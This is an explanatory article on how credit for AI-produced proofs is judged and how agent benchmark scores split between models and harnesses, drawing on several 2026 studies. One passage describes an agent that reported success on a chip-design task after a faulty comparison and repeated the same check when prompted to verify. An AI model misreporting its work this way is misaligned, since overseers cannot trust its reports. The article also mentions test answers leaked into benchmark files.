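On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The announcement is an untitled note in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

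OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* credits the proof to one of the company's internal models. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours.

Both proofs are correct, and both are in a form that a computer can check. Their origins look like this:

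| | Riemann hypothesis | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Famous since 1859 | One of the Millennium Prize problems |
| Source of the approach | Alpöge guided it, by Alpöge's own account | Disputed |
| Working out the proof | Claude, which moved well ahead of Alpöge toward the end | About 10,000 OpenAI agents |
| Checking | Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the community that maintains it | Computer-checked proof |

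Alpöge describes humans as contributing mainly at the beginning and Claude as leading at the end, but doesn't say who thought of the decisive idea. "Guiding" could mean telling Claude which branch of mathematics to use, or rejecting failed plans until a good one appeared. Anthropic benefits when Claude gets the credit, so outsiders should want to see the exchanges. But mathematicians seldom give away credit for a result like this one without a reason, which makes the account more believable.

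Live Science reports that in the Navier–Stokes dispute, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of adopting its approach after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

Both statements, as reported, could be true, because a researcher can hear that somebody is making progress with a certain method without seeing the work. Even a rumor like that is valuable, since it helps a team with limited computing power decide what to try. If someone at OpenAI then wrote the method into the agents' instructions, a human supplied the approach, though it would still be unclear which human. If the instructions contained only the problem, and the model had learned nothing about Buckmaster's work, the approach came from the agents.

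The scale of the search doesn't show whether the method came from the agents or from people. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked a combined 880,000 hours, or about a century. That would be enough to explore many approaches at once, with a proof checker to reject the failures, so the agents could credibly have found the method themselves. It would also be a sensible way to work out the details of one method that people had already chosen.

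The best evidence would be the agents' first instructions and the dates when people at OpenAI changed them. OpenAI could also rerun the original version of the model with only the problem statement, since later versions may have been trained on the proof. For Riemann, Anthropic could compare a run that starts from the bare conjecture with one that includes Alpöge's early guidance. If only the guided run succeeded, that would suggest the guidance mattered, but one pair of runs could easily mislead, and more would be very expensive.

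*Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) makes clear who did what in a much smaller project, which is still impossible to tell for Navier–Stokes. The project formalized a result in the physics of charged particles. Google's Gemini Deep Think wrote the original proof, Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean, and a mathematician acted as verifier. The mathematician found Gemini excellent at writing the proof but not terribly useful for advice afterward.

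### Levels of autonomy

Several groups have proposed scales to replace phrases like "AI-assisted", but the numbers mean different things on different scales. Level 4 is the highest in both *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using AI in mathematics and machine learning, and *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a review of automated research. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an open model for mathematics and search, also has a level 5.

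| Scale | Meaning of level 4 |
|---|---|
| *The Agentic Researcher* | The researcher brings an idea and a plan, then reviews and redirects the work while the agent runs |
| *ZGCM-1* | AI plans and carries out the work within objectives that people set |
| *AutoResearch AI* | AI conducts the research autonomously |

"Level 4 autonomy" could therefore describe a project that a person redirects every few hours or one that no person directs. On the *ZGCM-1* scale, AI reaches level 5 only if it also identifies the research objectives. People presumably chose the problems for both famous proofs, in which case neither rates above level 4.

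A single number can also hide differences within a project. The *ZGCM-1* team rated its own use of AI at level 4 for experiments and deployment, but at level 2 for designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms. These ratings are the developers' opinions, but they fit Suwannik's experience that the agent needed less help with programming than with deciding what counted as a fair comparison.

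Suwannik's study also shows a weakness in scales based on who is in charge. In *AutoResearch AI*, level 2 means that AI does substantial work while people remain responsible for verifying and accepting it. Suwannik kept that responsibility but left the code unaudited. The project therefore fits level 2, but that label would give readers too much confidence in the results.

Google DeepMind's scheme rates how autonomously an AI produced a result separately from the result's importance. In the paper on Aletheia, Feng and colleagues grade autonomy as H for primarily human work, C for collaboration, or A for essentially autonomous work. They add a number for mathematical novelty, from 0 for negligible to 4 for a landmark breakthrough. The eigenweights paper gets A2, meaning that an AI produced publishable mathematics essentially by itself. The team claimed no results at level 3 or 4.

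On this scheme, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is C4. It is certainly a landmark, and Alpöge's guidance rules out an A rating unless the guidance was trivial. Based on OpenAI's account, the Navier–Stokes result would be A4. If people had given the agents the method, C4 would be fairer, even if a machine wrote every line of the proof.

C4 still covers a very wide range, since a mathematician who makes one useful suggestion and one who works out half the argument would both be collaborators. Feng and colleagues therefore propose *human-AI interaction cards* to accompany the grades. A card lists the important exchanges in order, with what the person asked and what the AI produced, and links to the full prompts and outputs. For the Riemann proof, a card could show whether Alpöge's messages contained mathematical ideas, or mostly encouragement and decisions about which attempt to continue.

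A card's author has to choose which exchanges are important enough to include, because nobody would read every message in a project with thousands of agents. The author could leave out a hint to make the AI look good, or exaggerate it to get more credit. Publishing the full record alongside the card makes either distortion harder to hide. A card's account also begins with the conversation, so it would need an extra line for the number of other problems the team had tried.

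Checking can continue after publication. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results on October 6. The next day, OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. A grade of A for the withdrawn manuscripts on October 6 would have described how a machine produced them without indicating whether they were right.

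### OpenAI's figure for work without help

AI companies have started to measure autonomy across thousands of ordinary tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on November 18, 2026, estimates that in October, coding agents working without human intervention completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

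EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

Nobody watched each task to see whether a researcher stepped in. OpenAI's earlier September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), explains that the company used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that reviews the work and judges whether it succeeded. The analysis excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated its methodology for the November comparison, so the two reports' figures may not be comparable.

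Leaving out uncertain cases can distort the measured success rate. Suppose the classifier leaves 20 of 100 tasks unclassified and labels about 37 of the other 80, or 46%, as completed without help. The true rate across all 100 tasks would be 37% if all the uncertain tasks were failures and 57% if they were all successes.

The classifier could also overlook help that left no trace in the agent's records. A researcher might fix a file by hand, or give up on a failed attempt and start a new one with better instructions. If the classifier treated the second attempt as a separate task, it would record an unaided success, even though the researcher had used the first failure to improve the prompt. A sample that researchers labeled themselves would show how often the classifier misses such help.

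OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If agents did only two kinds of task, monitoring and serving code, at their August to October success rates, raising the share of monitoring from 20% to 60% would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. A real shift would probably be smaller, and researchers may also delegate harder work as they grow more confident, which would lower the rate. The doubling since March is therefore good evidence that agents have become more useful to OpenAI's researchers, but weaker evidence of how much the models improved.

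The figure is also easy to misread in the other direction. The 25% success rate counts only tasks that agents completed without human intervention, so the other 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after a short correction. Yet TechRadar introduced Udinmwen's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) by saying that agents fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks. The September report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one intervention. Those hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, although Fortune (2026) described them as the time agents took.

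Anthropic's figure measures something different. The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so a task can count even if a person helped. Anthropic weights tasks by the human working time they represent and relies partly on ratings from Claude. The 46% and 26% figures therefore don't show that OpenAI's agents are more independent.

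Both measures start after someone has decided a task is worth doing. In September OpenAI said people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. That may be changing, since the researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

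## Separating the model's share from the harness's share

To separate the model's influence on a score from the harness's, an evaluator has to vary each one while holding everything else fixed. A *crossed experiment* does this by running every model in every harness on the same tasks, with the same budget and grader. The evaluator can then write each result as a sum:

score = average + model effect + harness effect + task effect + model–harness interaction + noise

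The model effect is how far a model's average over all the harnesses lies above or below the overall average. The harness effect is how far a harness's average over all the models lies above or below it. Some tasks are harder for every agent, but these task effects cancel out of a comparison if every combination of model and harness is run on the same tasks. The interaction is how much better or worse a model does in a particular harness than the model and harness effects predict. Noise is the variation between runs of the same combination.

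*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) adds terms for models and harnesses that are unusually good at particular tasks. A harness with a good browser, for example, should help most with web research. The paper also applies the sum to the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of the percentage, because a sum of percentages could predict a score above 100%.

### Two models in two harnesses

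Suppose an evaluator runs two models in two harnesses and gets these scores:

| | Plain harness | Elaborate harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Model B | 55% | 58% | 56.5% |
| Average | 47.5% | 59% | 53.25% |

The effects are +3.25 points for model B, −3.25 for model A, +5.75 for the elaborate harness and −5.75 for the plain one. Without an interaction, A would score 53.25 − 3.25 − 5.75 = 44.25% in the plain harness. It scores 40%, so the interaction there is −4.25 points. In a two-by-two experiment the interaction is the same size in all four cells, and here it is positive for A in the elaborate harness and for B in the plain one.

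B leads by 15 points in the plain harness, but A leads by 2 in the elaborate one. An evaluator who had used only one harness would have published a ranking with no sign that it depended on the harness.

The evaluator can be confident that A gains more than B from the elaborate harness, but not that A overtakes B. With 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so A's 2-point lead could easily be chance. But the difference between the models changes by 17 points from one harness to the other, nearly four times the standard error of that change.

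Even B's higher average depends on how much weight each harness gets. If nine out of ten customers use the elaborate harness and the scores are weighted to match, A averages 58% and B averages 57.7%.

Squaring the effects shows how much each contributes to the variance among the four scores. The squares are 10.6 for the model (17% of the total), 33.1 for the harness (54%) and 18.1 for the interaction (29%). These shares describe only these two models and two harnesses. They leave out differences between tasks and between runs, which matters a great deal when comparing them with published figures.

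### A leaderboard with missing combinations

Crossed comparisons of agents used to be rare. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) looked for earlier results on the nine benchmarks in their *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and found that only two of the benchmarks had results for four or more of their chosen models in the same harness. They ran nine models on the nine benchmarks, which cover coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

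Kapoor and colleagues' grid was still far from complete. Most benchmarks had a harness designed for that type of task, and the team also ran a general-purpose harness on three of them. They left out Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, because they estimated the run would cost about $20,000.

The specialized harness beat the general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The better harness also depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better in the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots, so a leaderboard that used only one of these harnesses would have favored one company.

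An apparent harness effect can also come from the grader. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examines an airline customer-service test on which a general-purpose agent trailed a specialized one by 13 points on tasks that involved the database. The general agent often ended conversations in a way that never triggered grading. Only about half of its runs had real grades, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded those runs under the benchmark's own rule, without rerunning any agent, the overall gap disappeared.

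Gundlach, Brown and colleagues at MIT later used results for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to test whether models or harnesses mattered more to scores. They first predicted each score from the benchmark and the price of the run, which together explained about 52% of the variance. Adding the harness's identity improved the prediction more than adding the model's. In the most extreme cases, switching from the general harness to a specialized one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price.

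This result compares performance at a given price, so it doesn't show that harnesses matter more than models overall. Better models often cost more per token, so controlling for price removes some of the difference between models. Most of the harnesses also appeared on just one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell a good harness from an easy benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues reduced that problem by accounting for the benchmark first, but removing it would require running more of the harnesses on several benchmarks. The prices may also contain errors, because Liu found a cost column that counted some model calls twice, and more so for some entries than others.

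Hardy and colleagues analyzed a larger set of results from the same leaderboard, with 29,923 runs, 13 harnesses and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. They didn't control for price, and found about even odds that scores varied more across models than across harnesses. The leaderboard's data show that a model's score depends heavily on the harness, but they aren't enough to tell whether the model or the harness matters more.

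### Large gaps for single models

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a controlled comparison of harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. The largest difference was 28 points. Starace published the hypotheses and design before collecting data, which makes it harder to present a striking comparison found afterwards as the planned one.

Starace tested five models in each of three harnesses on 139 questions at two levels of difficulty. He planned three attempts at each question for every pairing of model and harness, or 6,255 runs in total, of which 5,907 finished. The baseline harness used ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. In the third, the model wrote a plan without using any tools, then carried it out in a fresh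 conversation.

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the baseline harness and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. But these figures leave out runs that crashed because of a fault in how Anthropic's service reported failed attempts to read web pages. About 18% of the runs with the planner, actor and rater didn't finish. The gap between the two harnesses is 28 points without the crashed runs, 14 if they count as failures, and about 32 if they had all succeeded.

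The 28-point figure is based on the rough assumption that the crashed runs would have succeeded as often as the others. This may overestimate their success rate, since runs that have trouble reading web pages may well have unusually hard questions.

The harnesses also had different tools. The baseline had an interactive web browser, while the two planning harnesses had web search and a text editor. Starace had intended to give all three the same tools, and warns that comparisons with the baseline measure the combined effect of tools and structure. The two planning harnesses, which had identical tools, helped Opus by nearly the same amount in Starace's statistical model. Much of the 28-point gap could therefore be due to the tools, but the study can't show how much.

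The evidence that a harness's effect depends on the model is stronger. GPT-5.5's scores on the harder questions differed by only 6 points between its best and worst harness, and a statistical test clearly rejected the hypothesis that the harnesses affected all five models equally, whether or not crashed runs were included.

In October 2026, Li, Zhou and colleagues published a full cross of four harnesses and five models on three benchmarks, *Finding the Right Fit*. Including six more combinations that used Codex or Claude Code, it covered 6,204 runs. These are the scores on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, with averages added:

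| | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 40.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% | 39.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| Average | 32.4% | 31.4% | 27.9% | 34.6% | 31.6% |

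Claude leads GPT by 7.9 points in OpenHands and trails it by 30.2 in PI. As in the two-by-two example, it is less certain that the models' ranking reverses than that the gap between them depends on the harness (the interaction). Claude's lead in OpenHands is five tasks, 36 against 31, and could easily be luck, since its standard error is nearly nine points. GPT's lead in PI is 19 tasks, which is very unlikely to be luck. The gap changes by 38.1 points between the two harnesses, about three times the standard error of that change.

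Results on the other two benchmarks make a real interaction between model and harness more likely. On all three benchmarks, GPT's advantage over Claude was largest in PI, and Claude did best relative to GPT in OpenHands, though it led there on only two.

Models didn't always score highest with their makers' own harnesses. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of the benchmarks but trailed OpenHands by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 4, and Codex never gave GPT its highest score. These results count only one run per task, so the smaller differences may not hold up in repeated runs.

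### A harness share of 0.3%

SWE-Bench Pro V2, the repaired version of the software benchmark, seems to give the opposite result. Dan and colleagues crossed three open-weight models with three harnesses on all 642 tasks, for 5,778 runs:

| | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

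They then divided the variance in whether individual runs succeeded. Differences between tasks accounted for 31.7%, models for 2.65%, harnesses for 0.29% and the model–harness interaction for 0.36%. The remaining 65% was unexplained variation between runs on the same task. Because they counted only one run for each combination of task, model and harness, they couldn't separate luck from a model's or harness's particular strengths on a task.

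Harnesses with similar totals didn't solve the same tasks. GLM-5.3 solved 15 tasks in mini-swe-agent that it failed in Pi, and 21 in Pi that it failed in mini-swe-agent, so the outcome changed on 36 tasks even though the scores differ by only 0.9 points. The two harnesses together solved 635 of the 642 tasks, compared with 620 for Pi alone. Some of that increase would have come from running Pi twice, so not all of it is evidence that the harnesses complement each other.

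The harness also affected how many tokens the models used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, and its scores were almost the same. A company could reasonably choose its harness based on token use alone.

### Why the results seem to disagree

A 28-point gap and a 0.3% share are less contradictory than they look, because the gap compares two averages, while Dan and colleagues' shares describe the outcomes of single runs. Each run either succeeds or fails, and these outcomes vary greatly even when the agent stays the same.

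Suppose an agent succeeds in 45% of its runs in one harness and 55% in another, with the same number of runs in each. Each success rate is 5 points from the overall rate of 50%, so the variance due to the harness is 0.05² = 0.0025. The total variance of a success-or-failure outcome with a 50% success rate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The harness therefore accounts for 1% of the variance, although most buyers would consider a 10-point improvement important.

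By the same calculation, even the largest difference in the study, between Opus's 56% and 84% on GAIA, would account for about 9% of the variance. Averaging in models that gain less would reduce the harness's share further.

For SWE-Bench Pro V2, it is more informative to set aside the tasks and the unexplained variation and compare what remains. The model, harness and interaction shares add up to 3.3% of the total, and the model accounts for about 80% of that. Applying the same method to Li and colleagues' scores on Terminal-Bench 4 gives similar figures, but they change completely if the cross includes only Claude and GPT:

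| Combinations compared | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, three models | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 4, all five models | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench 4, only Claude and GPT | 42% | 13% | 46% |

The last two rows use the same harnesses, tasks and runs but different lists of models. With all five models, the model's share is large mainly because DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 score so much lower than the rest. With only Claude and GPT, the interaction is larger than the difference between the two models. Part of that interaction is luck, since each score comes from one run of 63 tasks, but the model's share still clearly depends on which models are included, so an evaluator could make the model look more important by adding a very weak one.

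A company choosing between two leading models should pay little attention to how a study divides score variance between model and harness if the study also included much weaker models. The company has already ruled those out and needs to know how the two leading models perform in the harness it will use.

The choice of harnesses matters in the same way. The SWE-Bench Pro V2 study used three general-purpose harnesses that let a model run commands and edit code, and the models already solved at least 84% of the tasks in each, which left little room for improvement. Similar scores in three similar harnesses don't show that a model would do as well in a bad one. A study that compared harnesses with very different tools or memory could find a much larger harness share, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest.

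Averages can also hide large interactions between model and harness. On Terminal-Bench 4, the four harness averages range only from 27.9% to 34.6%, so the harness's share is 2%. Yet Claude's score varies by 27 points across harnesses. GPT's changes partly offset Claude's, because GPT does best in PI, where Claude does worst.

The same thing happens across benchmarks. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested four harnesses with up to four models on six benchmarks, running each task four times. Including some extra comparisons, they analyzed 52,168 runs. Among other things, they measured how often an agent finished normally and left something the grader could evaluate, correct or not. They calculated the interaction as in the two-by-two example, by comparing each model-harness combination's result with the one expected from the model's and harness's averages.

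Kimi K2.7 in Codex finished properly 17.6 points less often than expected on a set of software repairs, but 14.4 points more often than expected on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts. The combination's average interaction across all six benchmarks was +0.1, so the average alone doesn't show how much Kimi and Codex affected each other on these two.

### How many harnesses a ranking needs

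To rank models, an evaluator needs to test them in enough harnesses for the interactions between model and harness to average out. Adding tasks in the same harness won't average them out, because a model that happens to suit that harness will keep its advantage on the new tasks.

Hardy and colleagues express this with a measure called *reliability*, which runs from 0 to 1 and indicates how well a ranking would hold up if the evaluator drew a new sample of similar tasks and harnesses. With n harnesses and an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark is

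reliability = V(model) / (V(model) + V(interaction) / n)

where V is the variance from each source. If the model and interaction variances are equal, two harnesses give a reliability of at most 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 0.67, however many tasks the evaluator uses. Six harnesses raise the maximum to 0.86. The harness effect doesn't appear in the formula, because a harness that raises every model's score equally leaves the order unchanged.

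On the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues estimate reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking complete agents, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models inside them. A leaderboard that is excellent for choosing which combination of model and harness to buy can therefore be a poor guide to which model is better. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, and on Online Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153.

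These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the model rankings from two harnesses would match. The estimate was 0.151 for Online Mind2Web (plausible range 0.004 to 0.577) and 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947). The two benchmarks almost certainly differ, but a third or fourth harness could easily change the exact figures.

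Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the projected reliability of an overall model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a balanced selection with far fewer tasks per benchmark, costing about $19,000, would be about as reliable as the full set, which costs more than $47,000. Evaluators could spend the savings on testing more harnesses.

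The right harness still depends on the question. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a leaderboard meant to predict ordinary use should stick to the harness people will use, and that one meant to find a model's maximum ability should try several and take the best. Taking the best inflates scores in the same way as choosing the best of twenty harnesses, so the evaluator should confirm the result on held-out tasks. A leaderboard meant to rank models in general should publish the results from every harness as well as the average.

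### Blaming the model or the harness for a failure

Crossed experiments show which combinations of model and harness fail more often, but a developer looking at one failed run wants to know what to fix. People often try to work this out from how the run ended, from its transcript, or from another run that succeeded, but any of these can lead them to a convincing wrong answer.

Whether a run crashes or ends normally with a wrong answer is not enough to tell if the harness or the model caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues report results for Kimi K2.7 on ClawMark, a test of office work that spans several days. In Codex, Kimi finished every run properly but scored only 12.0 out of 100. In OpenCode, it finished 88% of runs properly and scored 70.4. The model could evidently do much of the work, so the harness may have caused the low score in Codex even though every run there finished properly.

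The researchers then found the apparent cause. In some runs, Kimi wrote in its reasoning that it would take an action, but its reply contained neither the action nor any text. This happened in 40.5% of runs in Pi and 6.75% in Codex, the two harnesses where Kimi scored about 12. It never happened in OpenCode or DeepAgents, where Kimi scored 70.4 and 58.7.

In Pi and Codex, runs affected by the missing actions scored less than 1.3 points below unaffected runs in the same harness, so the missing actions can't explain a gap of 58 points. A developer who stopped after finding them would have fixed a real fault but probably gained very little. This comparison is easy and worth making before accepting an explanation of this kind.

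AI models can search far more transcripts than people can. Kapoor and colleagues used one to examine 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks and found that agents had met an obstacle in their environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The obstacles may not have caused all of these failures, because an agent may have already recovered from the error. On two of the benchmarks, almost every run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent succeeded.

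The researchers checked a sample of the transcripts that the AI had flagged. Such a check can reveal false alarms, but not faults that the AI missed. The search still found specific problems that people could confirm. In one, a benchmark required agents to return a blank answer if they couldn't find the information, while the harness required them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models lost points for giving an explanation instead of the blank that the grader required. In another, a customer-service harness contained real examples from the test.

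Dan and colleagues used an AI judge in a similar way, to decide whether the model or the task was to blame for each failed run of four agents. The judge flagged 54 tasks as possibly faulty, including 39 that a separate audit of the instructions and tests had missed. Engineers reviewed all 200 tasks flagged by either audit and rejected the flags on 45. The separate audit probably made most of these mistakes, so 45 out of 200 isn't the judge's own error rate. In 26 of the 45 cases, the supposed fault was that the instructions gave away the solution, which a failed run is unlikely to reveal. Still, more than a fifth of the flagged tasks turned out to be fine, so people need to check an AI's verdict before acting on it.

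The judge could attribute failures only to the model or the task, but some had another cause. In the study of three harnesses, the grader and the agents in Pi and OpenCode used different versions of Node, a program for running JavaScript. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt a component with its own version of Node, and the grader then crashed on it. Those runs counted as failures, although a mismatch between the harness and the grader caused them.

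Failures can also start outside the model and the harness. On Terminal-Bench 4, errors in the connection to the model's provider cut short 25 of Kimi K3's 62 runs in PI. Li and colleagues counted these runs as failures and attributed them to the harness's lack of resilience. Counting them this way is fair for judging which combination of model and harness works in practice, but a reader who wants to know how well Kimi can program in PI should discount the score heavily.

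Comparing two runs of the same model on the same task in different harnesses is more informative than reading a single transcript. Li and colleagues describe a task in which Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image. In both harnesses, PI and openJiuwen, it started the image editor GIMP without telling it to quit, so the program did not exit on its own. PI sets no time limit on commands unless the model specifies one, so that run hung until its 40-minute deadline. openJiuwen stopped the command after five minutes and reported the timeout to the model. Kimi then identified its mistake, found that GIMP had already written the image, checked it, and passed.

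Either an instruction to quit GIMP or a time limit on commands could have prevented the failure in PI. The model and the harness were both necessary causes, so there is no sensible way to divide the blame between them by percentage. The same harness would also do less harm to a model that sets its own time limits. GPT-6 Astra set them on 56% to 67% of its commands in PI, which may be one reason it did so well there.

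In the GIMP case, the transcripts show how the difference between harnesses changed the outcome. Other pairs are harder to interpret. One task asked for the design of a game-console chip whose video output had to match a reference exactly. Kimi K3 passed in the DeepSeek Harness. In openJiuwen, it compared frame 60 of its own simulation with frame 40 of the chip's output, found no differences, and reported success. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. openJiuwen had prompted Kimi to check its work again, but Kimi repeated the faulty comparison.

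The harness may have caused what looks like the model's mistake, since the same model avoided it in another harness. With one run in each, the difference could also be luck. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task in either harness and runs once in each, it will pass in the first and fail in the second 25% of the time. With five runs in each, the chance that it passes all five in the first and fails all five in the second is less than 0.1%.

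The best test is to change only the suspected cause and run the agent several more times. For the GIMP task, a developer could change PI only by adding a five-minute limit. If Kimi then usually passed, the missing limit would be a good explanation for its failure. The developer should also rerun the other tasks, because a limit that ends one agent's stuck program could also stop another agent's slow but necessary calculation.

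## Testing models with as little human design as possible

Adding a time limit to PI would test one part of a harness. Evaluators can also remove parts from an elaborate harness and measure how far the score falls, which machine-learning researchers call an *ablation*. They keep the model, tasks, hardware and time the same, so if the score drops when they remove the planner, the planner was helping. A crossed experiment can show that one harness beats another, but it seldom shows which part made the difference, because whole harnesses usually differ in many ways at once.

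When two parts of a harness do the same job, removing one at a time can understate their effect. Suppose a harness reminds the model to test its work and also runs the tests itself before accepting an answer. Removing either part might leave the score unchanged because the other still catches the mistakes, while removing both could lower it by ten points. An evaluator should therefore also remove parts together, or start from a bare harness and add them step by step.

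### Giving the model a computer

In October, researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL published a large experiment of this kind, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026). They rebuilt the common parts of machine-learning harnesses in one piece of software so that they could change one part without changing the rest.

They used MLE-bench, which turns 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle into tasks for agents. In one task, the agent has to identify individual whales from photographs of their tails. The agent writes and trains a program, then submits its predictions for unseen examples, and the grader ranks them against the human entries. The *percentile* is the share of human entries that the agent beat, and the *medal rate* is the share of competitions in which it would have won a medal. Every agent had one graphics processor,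 and most experiments used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on 29 of the competitions.

In the simplest set-up, the model could only write text. The harness put a summary of the data in the prompt, and the model had to reply with a complete program. The harness ran the program and sent back any error message. In the next set-up, the model worked in a coding environment, where it could open the files, run commands and debug its own program. Each attempt could last up to six hours.

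Access to the coding environment had by far the largest effect in the study. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 improved greatly, and even Gemma 4 31B, a much weaker model from Google, did better. Brilliantov and colleagues plot these gains but don't give the numbers. The models improved even though the harness no longer summarized the data for them.

The coding environment barely helped the early "preview" versions of DeepSeek's V4 models, but it clearly helped the final versions. The researchers believe the final versions had much more training as coding agents, and suggest that such training now provides what engineers used to build into the harness. If they are right, some of the human design has moved into the model's training, and removing parts of a harness can't reveal it.

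Some of the gain may have come from faults in the benchmark. In three of the 29 competitions, the files included the test answers or data that revealed them. The researchers ran their first experiments on these faulty versions, then repaired them before comparing Malena, their own simple agent, with other teams' harnesses. A model that can browse the files is more likely to find leaked answers than one that reads a summary. However, three competitions could change the medal rate by at most about ten percentage points, and the study reports no sign that the models used the leaks.

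### Search rules, one long session and several agents

Many machine-learning harnesses treat the work as a search. They prompt the model for a solution, score it, and use a rule to choose which earlier solution the model should improve next. The EPFL and Apple team tested four such rules over 24 hours, then removed the rule in a final version called Malena. In Malena, the model works in one session for the whole 24 hours and decides what to try. Whenever it stops early, the harness sends a message giving the time left and prompting it to continue.

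| Starting point for the next attempt | Average percentile | Malena's lead in medal rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The latest solution | 64.7 | 7.7 points (1.1 to 14.8) |
| The solution with the best validation score | 66.2 | 6.6 points (0.5 to 12.8) |
| A balance of high-scoring and little-explored solutions | 66.9 | 6.6 points (0.4 to 12.9) |
| None; every attempt starts afresh | 64.2 | 11.9 points (5.6 to 18.6) |
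| Malena chooses for itself | 69.3 | |

The researchers calculated these leads competition by competition, so that differences in difficulty cancel out:

Δ = (1/T) × Σ (Aₜ − Bₜ)

Here T is the number of competitions, and Aₜ and Bₜ are the average results of the two set-ups on competition t. A difference counted as significant if its 95% interval excluded zero. None of the four search rules was significantly better than another. Malena won significantly more medals than each of them, but was significantly ahead of only two of them in percentile.

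The intervals account for random variation between runs, based on three or four runs per competition at 24 hours, but not for variation from the choice of competitions. They are also wide. The largest gap between two search rules was 2.7 percentile points, with an interval from −1.4 to 6.6, so a search rule could still make a useful difference that the study was too small to detect.

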